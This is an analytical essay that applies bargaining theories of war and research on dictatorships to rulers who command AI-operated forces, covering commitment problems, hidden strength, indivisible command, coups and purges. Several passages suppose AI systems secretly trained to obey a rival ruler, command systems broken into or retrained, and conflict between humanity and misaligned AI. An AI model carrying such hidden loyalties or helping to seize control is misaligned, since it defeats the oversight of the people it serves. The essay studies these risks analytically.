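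A guaranteed peace requires that a strong A's chance of winning exceed the average by no more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is the same limit that applied to power shifts between patient rulers. Here the excess is 0.15 and the limit is 0.11. If fighting destroyed a fifth of the prize, the limit would be 0.25, and a fixed division with 0.56 for A would satisfy everyone. (B would still prefer to gamble on a low offer if he could dictate the terms, so the procedure matters even when a peaceful one exists.)

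Fey and Ramsay found uncertainty about the costs of war much less dangerous. If both rulers know *p* and are unsure only of how much the other would suffer in a war, they can divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning. Each then prefers peace, whatever his private costs. Rulers can therefore reach a bargain more easily when they are unsure of each other's tolerance for war than when they are unsure of the strength of each other's machines.

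Giving way can do harm even when it is easier, especially with three or more co-rulers. If A gives way to B, the third ruler may conclude that A dislikes fighting and make demands of his own. Fearon noted that a leader may choose a costly war to keep others from drawing that conclusion, and that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

### What supporters did for a threat

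Constituencies used to help with this problem, because a leader could risk his own position. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance, in which leaders repeatedly choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a domestic political penalty, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who keeps going anyway reveals something about what he is willing to fight for. Fearon expected democracies to send clearer signals than autocracies, because democratic leaders answer to stronger domestic audiences.

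Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that the audience can be a small elite instead of the public if the elite can coordinate to punish the leader, if it dislikes seeing him back down, and if foreigners can tell that he is vulnerable. Soviet leaders after Stalin met these conditions, as did the Argentine junta of 1976 to 1983, whose members removed three of their own presidents. Personalist dictators, who control the security services and appointments themselves, did not meet them.

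Weeks tested this on international disputes from 1946 to 1999 by measuring how often the target of a threat responded with military action. With other factors held at typical values, the estimated probability of a military response was about 0.27 when a democracy or a single-party regime made the threat, 0.37 for a military regime and 0.48 for a personalist one. This evidence is indirect because it covers how targets reacted, not what they believed. Weeks considered whether personalist regimes might have weaker armies, but thought this unlikely to explain the result.

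Co-rulers who each command obedient forces look more like personalist dictators than like the Soviet Politburo, because their partners can see everything but cannot remove them without a fight. If Weeks is right, they should find it harder than members of a junta would to make their threats to each other credible.

How much they lose depends on whether audience costs reveal information, which Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008) doubt in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*. Earlier models mostly treated the prize as indivisible. When rivals can divide it, a public commitment also gives a leader leverage, because a leader who would be punished for accepting little has to be offered more. Weak leaders therefore have a reason to make the same commitment as strong ones. To stand out, a strong leader has to commit to demanding so much that no deal is acceptable to both sides, and war follows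 even though both are now fully informed.

Tarar and Leventoğlu found that moderate commitments can still help, but in a different way. Suppose that A would publicly commit himself whether he was weak or strong, so B learns nothing about A's strength from the commitment. Suppose also that it forces B's low offer up from 0.36 to 0.50. Gambling on the low offer now saves B less, so he gives it up once he is about 57 per cent sure that A is strong, instead of 73 per cent.

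Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, the best attempt to measure the overall effect, also suggests that audiences do some good. It estimated each country's audience costs from its behaviour in disputes between 1993 and 2007, without assuming that democracies had higher ones. Raising one country's audience costs usually made it start more disputes, because it could count on standing firm. But raising them equally for both countries made peace more likely in 80 per cent of pairs, since each became warier of provoking the other. Losing audiences on both sides would presumably make peace less likely, though applying a finding about countries to co-rulers is speculative. The harm might come from weaker deterrence at least as much as from poorer information.

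### Mobilisation and leaks

Human armies also made it harder to hide a planned attack. A ruler had to move troops and brief officers, any of whom might warn the other side. A ruler with automated forces might only need to change the machines' instructions. Rivals could still see large increases in computing power or electricity use, but they could not tell from these what the machines were for.

The value of leaks is easy to exaggerate. The people who removed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first made sure of the secret police, of majorities in two governing bodies, and of party officials across the country. Khrushchev did not find out, which Weeks attributes to his lack of control over the secret police. Dozens of people can evidently keep a secret if the man they are keeping it from has no police force of his own. (Secrecy inside dictatorships is a subject in itself.)

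Some of the uncertainty also came from the people whose support rulers needed. Fearon wrote that leaders may know better than their rivals how willing their population is to support a long war. In a coup, much depends on whether soldiers will obey, and perhaps nobody knows until the order comes. Machines that reliably obeyed would remove that doubt. But it could return in a worse form if somebody who built or trained a ruler's AI systems had secretly made them obey another ruler in a crisis.

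### Secrets that cannot be shown

*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) argues that soldiers and leaders have found many believable ways to reveal their capabilities while giving up little. It gives the example of Bismarck, who in 1887 showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations.

Unlike a treaty, some sources of strength can lose their value when a rival learns about them. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to far more than 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and knew much more than the Russians did about its own recently reformed and relatively untested army. Its leaders were willing to compromise,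 but Russia, confident in its strength, conceded almost nothing. According to Fearon, Japan could not correct Russia's mistake because the Russians would not have believed mere claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

Much of a co-ruler's strength could be of a kind that he would lose by revealing it. Suppose A has found a way to break into B's command system. If he demonstrates it, B will repair the fault, but if he only mentions it, B has no reason to believe him. A hidden loyalty to A in B's machines would be even harder to reveal without losing it. B would also be mistaken about his own strength, and he could not discover this by inspecting A's forces, however thoroughly.

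### Judging the strength of a rival's AI

Goldstein examined the problem of measuring strength when the rivals are humanity and AI systems whose goals conflict with humanity's, who can reason strategically, and who are about as powerful as people. Using the same *p* and *d*, he argues that war between them is a significant risk. They would tend to disagree about who would win, AI capabilities might grow in sudden jumps, and the two sides would lack the shared conventions, such as sparing civilians or stopping at a coastline, that help human enemies keep wars limited. He proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, making AI systems more like humans, and giving them a place in democratic politics.

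His reasons for expecting disagreement apply in part to human rulers who would fight through AI. Test scores can't be converted into chances of victory, and wars over digital systems have little history from which to judge the odds. Training produces strategies that nobody wrote down and that developers cannot easily read, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising in a real fight. Other reasons do not apply, such as the possibility that people would wrongly assume AI can only be a docile servant.

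Goldstein also considers the objection that victory may be equally hard for both sides to predict, in which case they need not disagree. In the earlier example, if neither ruler knows whether *p* is 0.4 or 0.7, both will estimate it at 0.55, and in the model any division that gives A between 0.495 and 0.595 keeps the peace. Goldstein replies that AI and humanity would analyse evidence differently and would bluff. The objection still matters a great deal for co-rulers, because two human rulers advised by similar AI systems might well analyse evidence in the same way. For them, the main danger is that one ruler finds out more than the other.

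Rulers have a reason to test their own forces in secret. Suppose B thinks A is as unsure of A's strength as B is, and so offers him 0.495, which is what A expects from a fight. A secret test before answering would let A accept the offer if he is weak and fight for an expected 0.63 if he is strong. On average this gives him 0.5625, so the test is worth up to 0.0675, or nearly 7 per cent of the prize. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) show in *Learning When to Fight* that, in general, an offer that leaves a rival just willing to accept also gives him the strongest reason to investigate.

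In their model, the risk of war is highest when testing is moderately expensive. If testing costs too much, nobody does it and the rivals settle. If it is cheap, everyone assumes that a test has taken place and bargains accordingly. At a moderate cost, a ruler cannot tell whether his rival is informed, and may provoke an uninformed rival with an offer suited to an informed one. AI could make private testing cheaper, for instance through simulated battles, but this might raise or lower the risk of war, depending on how expensive testing was to begin with.

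*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two rivals who begin with no secrets and then choose how much to invest in military capacity. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its capacity, even though this creates a risk of war. Co-rulers who start with identical AI systems and full knowledge of each other could therefore lose that knowledge through their own choices.

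### Whether surveillance and forecasting would help

AI might also help rulers judge each other's strength and intentions. It could search communications, track machines and purchases, and estimate the outcome of a fight better than any general staff. If both rulers had the same evidence and the same competent forecaster, they should reach the same estimate of *p* and have little left to bluff about.

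However, better intelligence on one side can make disagreement worse. Japan had a more accurate view of the 1904 war than Russia did, partly because it had better spies, and the gap between their views helped cause the war. If A's AI discovers that B is weak while B still believes himself strong, A will demand more and B will refuse. Surveillance therefore makes peace more likely when it works about equally well in both directions and each ruler knows what the other has seen. Neither ruler has much reason to arrange this unprompted, since each would be better off watching the other without being watched.

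Experience could settle some disagreements. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Tchaouchev's work on fifteenth-century artillery, which found that uncertainty about how effective early cannon were fuelled conflict, and that demonstrations in battle later reduced it by bringing states' beliefs closer together. Co-rulers might get similar evidence from wars abroad. But cannon changed little between battles, while an AI system might change every few months, so results could become outdated before the rulers agreed on what they meant.

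### Long wars and short coups

Powell raised two objections to explaining war by hidden information. The first is that many wars last too long. If two sides fight because they disagree about their strength, they should learn from the fighting who is right and then settle. Yet 70 of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell quotes Fearon's later observation that after a few years the fighters usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve quite accurately. Something else must keep those wars going. Fearon allowed, and Powell accepted, that hidden information might explain their early phases.

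For co-rulers, why fighting starts may be nearly all that a theory needs to explain. A coup can be over in a day, before anyone has learned much from the fighting, and the loser may not survive to negotiate. If an attempted seizure of power turned into a long civil war, hidden strength might explain why it began, but the commitment problem would better explain why it continued.

Powell also objects that the standard models give a strange account of some wars. In those models, a ruler who knows exactly what would satisfy his rival will always concede it, however much it is, because he keeps whatever the fight would have destroyed. So war should become less likely as the rivals get to know each other. In the 1930s the opposite happened. Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, and became more willing to fight as it grew surer of them. A few days before the war, the British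 foreign secretary wrote of Hitler's demands in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

The same could happen to co-rulers. B may tolerate A for years because he thinks A only wants a larger budget, then attack when he discovers that A wants to rule alone and would use each concession to get there. Learning the truth would then end the peace, which only a binding promise could have preserved.

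Private information will therefore probably remain a problem among co-rulers until they deliberately address it, whether by sharing logs or by having their AI systems make disclosures that each side can verify. Obedient machines remove some old uncertainties, but rulers would still gain from bluffing, and they would lose some of their most important advantages by revealing them. The danger seems greatest when the systems are new and fighting destroys little. In the example, if fighting would destroy about a quarter of the prize or more, some division would satisfy both a weak and a strong A, whatever B believed about the odds. B might still have to give up the chance to gamble on a lower offer.

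## Theory: stakes that cannot be divided

Even if two co-rulers can rely on each other's promises and know exactly how strong each of them is, it seems they could still fight over a prize that cannot be divided. Suppose each has an even chance of winning, and a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each ruler then expects 0.4 from fighting, so if the prize could be divided, both would accept any division that gives each of them between 0.4 and 0.6. If it cannot be divided, one ruler gets nothing and would rather fight.

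A weak enough ruler might give up the prize without a fight, if he would lose more by fighting than he could expect to win. In Fearon's $100 example, where a fight costs each side $20, a ruler with a 10 per cent chance of winning expects to lose $10 by fighting, so he would do better to give up the whole sum. War follows only if both sides have more than a 20 per cent chance of winning. A co-ruler who expects to be killed if he loses may also do better to yield, since he would lose his life as well as the prize.

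### Ways to divide a throne

Fearon also named abortion in domestic politics as an issue that might resist division, though neither that example nor the Spanish throne wholly convinced him. He proposed side payments, concessions on other issues, taking turns and drawing lots as remedies. Payment has worked even for large territories, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war.

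Yet rivals often do none of these things. A quarrel over the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, and Fearon doubts that it occurred to anyone to let the two candidates reign in alternate years. This was physically possible, but it would have broken so many conventions that it could not have worked domestically. Fearon also notes that princes bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism. The leaders who negotiated after the First World War could not trade it as freely as those at the Congress of Vienna a century earlier, partly because of how their own people would have reacted. He concludes that the issues behind wars may often be indivisible in practice, but usually because of domestic politics or some other mechanism rather than the issues themselves.

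### Powell's lottery

Powell went further and argued that indivisibility does not explain war at all. A war over something indivisible is a kind of lottery, in which each side gets the object with some probability and both suffer losses from fighting. The rivals could avoid those losses by holding a lottery with the same odds instead. In the example above, each ruler expects 0.5 from tossing a coin and 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer the coin.

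The argument works for any odds and for any wasteful way of settling a dispute, however complicated. It also works for rulers who love risk, whom Fearon's model had to exclude. Such a ruler might refuse a guaranteed half of the prize, but he has no reason to refuse a gamble with the same odds and less waste.

The ruler who loses the coin toss has nothing, but if his forces are intact, he can still expect 0.4 from a fight. He would break the agreement, and because both rulers can foresee this, a toss cannot prevent the war. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which both parties would prefer arbitration to an expensive lawsuit if their chances were about the same in either, but only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. Powell therefore treats indivisible stakes as a case of the commitment problem, and counts two rational causes of war where Fearon counted three.

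He also assumes that the rivals agree on the odds of winning. If each ruler thinks he has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 0.56 from a fight but only 0.5 from a fair coin toss. Rulers who cannot see each other's strength may therefore reject a lottery even when both would honour the result.

Many small draws are easier to enforce than a single large one. Suppose a prize of 1 arrives every year, the rulers value next year's prize at δ = 0.9 of this year's, and each year they toss a coin for all of it. The loser gets nothing this year but can expect half of every later prize, which is worth 4.5 to him today. A fight would be worth 4, so he accepts the loss. In general, he accepts it if δ is greater than 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If fighting destroyed only a twentieth of the prize, a fight would be worth 4.75 and he would attack.

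Lotteries may have suited the Mafia's construction contracts partly because a family that lost one contract could hope to win the next. A lottery works only if a win does not make the winner much stronger. If winning one toss raised the winner's chance of winning a fight to 90 per cent, he would expect 7.2 from attacking and only 5.5 from taking his prize and continuing the lottery.

### Why people refuse to share

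Researchers who study homelands and holy places think this kind of reasoning is incomplete. In *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, Toft (2001) objected to side payments as a remedy before Powell wrote. She argued that one must still explain why some people accept the payment and others do not. The Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens all refused.

Her own explanation is that an ethnic group may see its homeland as a part of its identity that it cannot trade, while a state may hold on to even worthless land because it fears that giving it up would encourage other groups to make similar demands. War becomes likely when a group demands independence and the state fears setting a precedent. Between 1991 and 1994, Russia feared setting a precedent in both Tatarstan and Chechnya, but it went to war only with Chechnya, which demanded independence, while Tatarstan asked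 only for more autonomy.

Ron Hassner argues on the web page *holy places* that sacred sites are indivisible because of how believers experience them. He thinks rival groups can share only minor folk shrines, where sharing matters least. Disputes may also harden with age. In *The Path to Intractability*, Hassner describes how the parties come to see the land as a single whole with clear boundaries and find it harder to think of a substitute for it. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* takes a more hopeful view of such conflicts, based on evolutionary and cognitive research into religion.

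Goddard (2009), in *Constructing Indivisibility*, puts more weight on how politicians justify their claims. She does not think attachment to a place settles whether it can be divided, since politicians can use identity strategically. Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) quotes her account, in which politicians choose language to win support at home or put pressure on an opponent, mostly without wanting a violent conflict. That language can then leave them unable to recognise the other side's claim as legitimate. Goddard complains that rational-choice theories "assume away" indivisibility, which can be a social reality even if it is not an objective one.

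Both Powell and his critics can be right if a peaceful settlement has costs of its own. Powell's comparison treats a prize won by lot as worth at least as much as the same prize won in battle. But a king who won his crown on a coin toss might find that nobody obeyed him, and a government that gambled for a holy city might fall within the week. Let *k* be the share of the prize that is lost because the rivals settled in this way. (This is an extension of Powell's model, which has no such term.) A lottery is then worth *p*(1 − *k*) to ruler A, and fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*), so he prefers the lottery only if

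*k* < *d*,

and the same goes for ruler B. If the disgrace of drawing lots costs 0.3 of the prize and a war costs 0.2, evenly matched rulers expect 0.35 from the lottery and 0.4 from fighting. They would fight even if both were certain to honour the result.

### Rulers without an audience

Most of that disgrace comes from people whose support the ruler needs. If he stops needing them, *k* should fall, and indivisibility should become a weaker cause of conflict. Co-rulers without constituencies would be at least as free as the old princes to sell a province, swap it, or toss a coin for it. Thrones were worth fighting over largely because subjects, officials and soldiers obeyed whoever sat on them. A crown would also be worth less to these co-rulers, because an automated army obeys whoever holds its credentials.

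This is an inference from research on states and ethnic groups, and some kinds of indivisibility would remain under a few rulers. A ruler may himself believe that a city is sacred, or may find it unbearable to rank second. Such convictions matter more when only a few people rule, because each stubborn ruler is a large part of the government. The fear of precedent that Toft describes requires other claimants but not a mass audience. With three co-rulers, A may refuse B a small concession because C would immediately ask for the same. The rulers might also have irreconcilable aims for the long-term future, which no division of present wealth would satisfy.

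Losing constituencies probably lowers *d* as well, so the change favors a lottery only if *k* falls further. If *k* drops from 0.3 to 0.02 while *d* drops from 0.2 to 0.05, a lottery that used to be worse than fighting becomes better. A larger fall in *k* is plausible when *k* consists of public disgrace. It is much less plausible when *k* comes from technical difficulties in dividing the stake, because those do not depend on public opinion.

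### The final say over an AI system

Supreme command over an AI system is probably the best candidate for a stake that is technically impossible to divide. The system cannot carry out contradictory orders from two rulers, so some rule has to determine whose order it follows.

Engineers can divide control of an AI system in more ways than anyone could divide a throne. They could have the system obey A on naval matters and B on policing, act only when both rulers agree, or choose at random when they disagree. Software can also be copied, so each ruler could have his own complete system and half of the computers to run it on.

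Each arrangement wastes part of the prize. A system that acts only when both rulers agree favours whoever prefers inaction, and it may react too slowly if a foreign power attacks. Two separate armies may defend the country less well than one. Nobody has measured these losses, but suppose they come to a tenth of the prize. Evenly matched rulers who divide command then get 0.45 each. That is better than fighting if *d* is 0.2, since a fight is then worth 0.40 to each, but worse if *d* is 0.05, since a fight is then worth 0.475. So if fighting would destroy little, co-rulers might fight over an inconvenience that earlier rulers would have tolerated.

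Hassner's work on territory also suggests, if it carries over, that command may become harder to divide over time. Co-rulers who begin with separate systems can divide command fairly easily. After some years of shared data and networks and joint planning, separating the systems might be much harder, and each ruler might have come to think of the whole as his.

The authority to change the system is harder to share than the authority to use it. Whoever can retrain the system or rewrite its standing instructions can undo every other division of command. The rulers could require both signatures for these changes too, but that arrangement would last only until one of them found a way around it, and he might then control everything. That would be the sudden power shift in Powell's condition for war, so the stake's indivisibility matters mainly because it makes the commitment problem worse.

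The same problem limits side payments. If the odds are again even, with *d* at 0.2 and δ at 0.9, a fight is worth 4 to B. Suppose B could sell A the final say, which would raise A's chance of winning a fight to 95 per cent. A can offer B all of this year's prize. From next year on, though, A could get 0.76 a year by force, so B can count on only the remaining 0.24. The best offer B has reason to believe is therefore worth about 3.2 to him, which is less than he expects from fighting, so he refuses. If the final say raised A's chance to only 75 per cent, the offer would be worth 4.6 and B would sell. Co-rulers can therefore trade titles, palaces and provinces much more easily than command of the army.

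A lottery for command might be easier to enforce than one for a throne, if the winner gains control at the moment of the draw. The loser's chance of winning a fight would then fall from 50 per cent to perhaps 5. If he expected to be killed for fighting, he would probably accept the result. He would be at the winner's mercy, but no more so than after losing a fight. The rulers would need a way to transfer control before the loser can refuse, and each would have to be sure that the other had not rigged it.

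## Models and statistics of power sharing in dictatorships

Most of the theory so far comes from the study of war between states, but political scientists have also modelled dictators and their allies directly, and they have decades of records to test the models on. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik identifies two features of dictatorships that apply just as well to co-rulers: no independent authority can enforce agreements among the people at the top, and those people can always use violence to settle their disagreements.

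A dictator's allies, unlike rulers empowered by AI, are strong because other people follow them. Officers follow a general, members follow a party secretary, and a region follows its leading families. Every result below relies on these followers at some point, so each has to be reconsidered once machines replace them.

### How dictators fall

Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, a category that excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them lost power.

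| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here include anyone from the leader's inner circle, the government or the security forces, so these coups need not involve soldiers. Insiders still account for most of the cases on the list when Svolik excludes leaders who lasted less than a year.

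The table shows who removes dictators, but not how often shared rule breaks down, because it omits failed coups, purged allies, and partners who got along. Violence is also less common than the word "coup" suggests. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same period broke official rules or conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved overt violence.

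Automation might prevent uprisings and resignations under public pressure. If we leave out those 62 cases, insiders account for 85 per cent of the remaining removals. This figure is not a forecast, because it assumes that insiders would go on removing leaders as often as before. Some insiders probably acted because crowds in the street had made the leader a liability, and insiders usually needed soldiers and officials to accept the result.

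### Power taken by stealth

To explain why allies so often remove the dictator they helped to power, Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), models a dictator who can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense. The allies can deter him only by threatening a coup, which might fail. They also cannot fully observe what he does, so when he replaces a general, they may not know whether the change is routine or the start of a power grab.

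A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much room this gives him. Suppose the allies have an even chance of winning a fight, a fight destroys a tenth of the prize, and the two sides share equally whatever peace saves. The allies expect 0.45 from fighting and get 0.50 in peace. Now the dictator tries to take over part of the security service. If he succeeds, the allies' chance of winning drops to 30 per cent and their peaceful share to 0.32. They would rather rebel in time, for 0.45, if they knew what he was doing. But if they only suspect it, with probability *g*, waiting is worth

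0.50 − 0.18*g*,

which is more than 0.45 as long as *g* is below about 0.28. He can get away with anything that looks at least 72 per cent likely to be innocent. He also has good reason to try, because success raises his share from 0.50 to 0.68, whereas a rebellion would only lower what he can expect to 0.45. The attempt is worthwhile unless it has more than a 78 per cent chance of provoking a rebellion.

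If the leader succeeds several times, the allies can no longer threaten him at all. Svolik therefore expects two kinds of dictatorship: contested autocracies, where the allies can still check the leader, if imperfectly, and established autocracies, where he has effectively monopolised power. Svolik expects the move from contested to established autocracy to be rare but to recur in all kinds of dictatorships. Established autocrats tend to lose office for reasons unconnected with their inner circle: a foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

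More destructive fighting would not help the allies here. If a fight destroyed 40 per cent of the prize instead of 10, they would expect only 0.30 from rebelling, while the same power grab would leave them with 0.38, so they would not rebel even if they caught him in the act. The threat of destruction therefore deters preventive attacks but also protects a usurper. Co-rulers whose forces are very hard to disable might avoid open conflict and still end up with a single ruler.

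The timing of purges suggests that leaders understand this balance. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators eliminate rivals when a coup is temporarily unlikely, rather than when the danger is greatest. A dictator who has just taken power in a coup has such an opening, because the remaining elites are less able to remove him for a while. For the leader, a purge at that point resembles a preventive attack. A co-ruler might have a similar opening while another ruler's systems are being repaired or moved to new hardware.

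The assumption that power changes hands in small steps that leave traces fails under AI. A dictator who wants control of an army has to promote his own people, which takes years, and his allies can read the lists of promotions. Someone could take over an automated army without leaving such a trail. But each co-ruler has his own forces, so a partner who wants to weaken him must break into those forces, whereas a dictator can often weaken an ally by signing a dismissal.

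### Councils, parties and open books

Better information should help a ruler's allies, and *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik, 2013) argues that councils, parties and legislatures provide it in a dictatorship. Through regular meetings with fixed rules, the allies can see what the ruler is doing and notice if he breaks the rules. But this works only as long as the allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

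The model, which Boix and Svolik set out in an earlier draft, starts with a ruler who is too weak to govern alone. He recruits allies and promises each a share of the benefits. There are benefits to share only in good years, and only the ruler knows which years are good. An ally who receives nothing therefore can't tell whether the year was bad or the ruler kept his share. If the allies always believed him, the ruler could claim that every year was bad and never share anything.

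Their one remedy is to join a challenger. Suppose a rebellion succeeds if more than a fraction *m* of the allies join it, a loyal ally receives *b* if the ruler survives, and a failed rebel suffers a punishment *r*. Each ally has a slightly different private impression of what the challenger is offering. An ally who is exactly undecided has no idea whether most of the others are more or less impressed than he is, so to him every turnout is equally likely, and the rebellion fails with probability *m*. Loyalty is then worth *mb*, and rebellion is worth the challenger's offer minus *mr*. He joins if

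offer > *m*(*b* + *r*).

Suppose *m* is 0.8, *b* and *r* are both 1, and the challenger's offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the ruler pays his allies, they rebel only if the offer is above 1.6, which has a 20 per cent chance. If he pays them nothing, they rebel if it is above 0.8, which has a 60 per cent chance. An honest ruler faces the 60 per cent risk in every bad year unless he can show his allies the accounts and convince them that the payments will resume, so a council where he can do this protects him as well as them.

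Boix and Svolik tested two predictions. The first is that institutions collapse when the balance of power shifts markedly towards the ruler. They could not observe that balance directly, so they used the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War as stand-ins. Both affected whether legislatures existed, in the direction the model predicts. The second prediction is that ruling coalitions with institutions last longer and suffer less from economic downturns. Their data on leaders' tenures also agreed with this.

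These results are weaker than they look. Parties and legislatures are very common in dictatorships (80 to 90 per cent had at least one party from 1950 to 1990), so having one cannot be much of a safeguard in itself. Gehlbach and colleagues warn against taking such institutions at face value without explaining why powerful people would comply with them. Rulers may also allow a parliament because they already face no danger, in which case the parliament would be a result of stability, not its cause. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) concludes that empirical support for the view that legislatures stabilise autocracies is still limited.

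AI affects both halves of the argument, the allies' threat to the ruler and their ability to monitor him. The allies in the model are notables with local influence who together supply the strength the ruler lacks. If machines supply it instead, he can pass the threshold at which he no longer needs allies, and the model predicts that he will then drop the council. Co-rulers with their own forces are in a stronger position because their threat never depended on local followings. The argument about monitoring may apply less well. Members of a council that meets every week can see budgets and appointments, but they cannot tell from minutes and a seating plan whether someone has secretly retrained the air defences.

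### Coups as coordination among officers

A threat of rebellion is credible only if enough people would act on it together. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a military coup as a coordination problem. Most officers care more about being on the winning side and not shooting at other soldiers than about who governs, so each tries to do what he expects the others to do. The plotters' main task is to convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they try to seize the radio station.

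*Institutions as Signals* examines the same problem from the ruler's side. If plotters depend on coordination and the spread of information, he can disrupt both. In a crisis, he enlarges his coalition so that each potential plotter matters less, and he uses institutions to show the rank and file how strong he is. The paper uses the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo as its example.

Boix and Svolik put less weight on expectations. If all the allies knew exactly what the challenger was offering, then for a wide range of offers, the success of a rebellion would depend only on what they believed about each other. But if their private impressions of the offer differ slightly, the result depends on payments, punishments and the number of people needed, as in the rule above. Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations alone could be decisive when the stakes are so high. The two accounts may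 describe different stages. Allies who are deciding whether to plot have weeks to weigh what they would gain, but once a coup is under way, an officer who must quickly choose a side mostly wants to know who is winning.

A machine that obeys whoever holds the right credentials would do so regardless of who is winning a coup. This removes the plotters' coordination problem and much of the protection against coups, because there would be no officers who could wait until the outcome was clear. A radio broadcast claiming victory would also accomplish nothing.

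Coordination is also what makes most coups short. Once officers think one side has won, they all join it, and the fighting stops with most of the army intact. Two automated forces that each obey one ruler would not tip in this way. If the attacker fails to capture his partner's credentials at the outset, both forces might simply go on fighting until one of them was wrecked. (The old problem could return in an odd form if the designers had told the machines to obey the legitimate government. They would then have to decide which ruler that was, and might look to each other for the answer.)

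### Three rulers, none of whom can trust a partner

With three or more rulers, two can ally against a third, but fear of what would happen next may protect him. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) built a model of this, which Gehlbach and colleagues retell. Any group inside the ruling coalition can expel the others if its combined power is greater than theirs. The survivors share the spoils in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise, so the survivors may then turn on each other.

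Give rulers A, B and C strengths of 3, 4 and 5. They begin with 25, 33 and 42 per cent of the spoils. None of them can expel the other two alone, since even C has only 5 against 7. Any two could expel the third:

- A and B could expel C, with 7 against 5. B would then be stronger than A and would expel him.
- A and C could expel B, with 8 against 4. C would then expel A.
- B and C could expel A, with 9 against 3. C would then expel B.

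If two of the three rulers joined to remove the third, the weaker of the two would be removed next, so he refuses to join. All three stay in power, although they have no court or council and do not trust each other.

This depends on the stronger side always winning. The result changes if each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its strength. Polborn and Polborn used a rule of this kind when they found most arrangements of three rulers unstable. B and C would then beat A nine times out of ten, and B would win the fight with C that followed about 39 per cent of the time, rather than never. If fighting destroys nothing, B can expect 35 per cent of the spoils, compared with his present 33, and C can expect 55 instead of 42, so they attack.

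The balance would also break down if two of the rulers could trust each other. If A and B could bind themselves never to turn on each other, they could expel C and divide everything between them, raising A's share from 25 to 43 per cent and B's from 33 to 57. Binding promises are a danger here to whoever is left out, although they look like a remedy in nearly every other result in the theory. A device that lets only some of the co-rulers trust each other could therefore be worse than having no such device.

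AI also undermines the assumption that a defeated ruler's strength disappears with him, because his captured machines could go straight to the winners. If A took 3 of C's 5 units and B took 2, they would have 6 each, and neither could expel the other. A might agree to join B against C on those terms if he trusted B to divide the machines as planned.

The model also assumes that strengths stay fixed. If C's systems improved until his strength exceeded 7, he could expel both partners at once. Shortly before that point, A would lose nothing by joining B against C, because B would eliminate him if he joined and C would if he did not.

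### Leaving the resistance to someone else

*Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) examines why a ruling group that could stop a leader from taking over may fail to do so. One explanation is free riding. Everyone in the group is safer if somebody stands up to the leader, but whoever does so risks prison or worse, so each would prefer that someone else did it.

When potential resisters cannot coordinate, the chance that nobody resists grows with their number. Suppose one resister is enough to stop the leader, and anyone who resists loses half of what they would lose if the power grab succeeded. A lone potential resister would always act, because the power grab would otherwise succeed. With more than one, in the usual solution of this game, each resists only some of the time. The chance that nobody resists is then 25 per cent with two potential resisters, 35 per cent with three and 46 per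 cent with ten.

Records of coup attempts since 1946, with 2,515 observations, one for each autocracy in each year, fit this pattern. The relevant attempts are those in which insiders tried to replace the leader but keep the regime. As the ruling party becomes stronger, the estimated probability of such an attempt by the military falls to nearly zero. Party officials also attempt fewer coups where the military is strong. Armoured forces are poorly suited to coups, so a party facing a mechanised army has less reason to expect the generals to remove the leader on its behalf. A one-standard-deviation increase in mechanisation is associated with a 12 per cent rise in the likelihood of a coup attempt by the party.

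Coups are an imperfect measure of resistance because elites may also stay quiet when they are content, although the estimates try to allow for this. Distrust is harder to rule out because it would produce much the same figures as free riding. A general may hold back because he fears that the party would side with the leader against him, rather than because he hopes that the party will resist the leader in his place. The finding about armoured forces somewhat favours free riding but is not conclusive.

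Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that elites who are not united can lose their influence over a dictator even when he shares a great deal of power with them. Earlier work assumed that elites coordinate more easily as a dictator shares more power with them.

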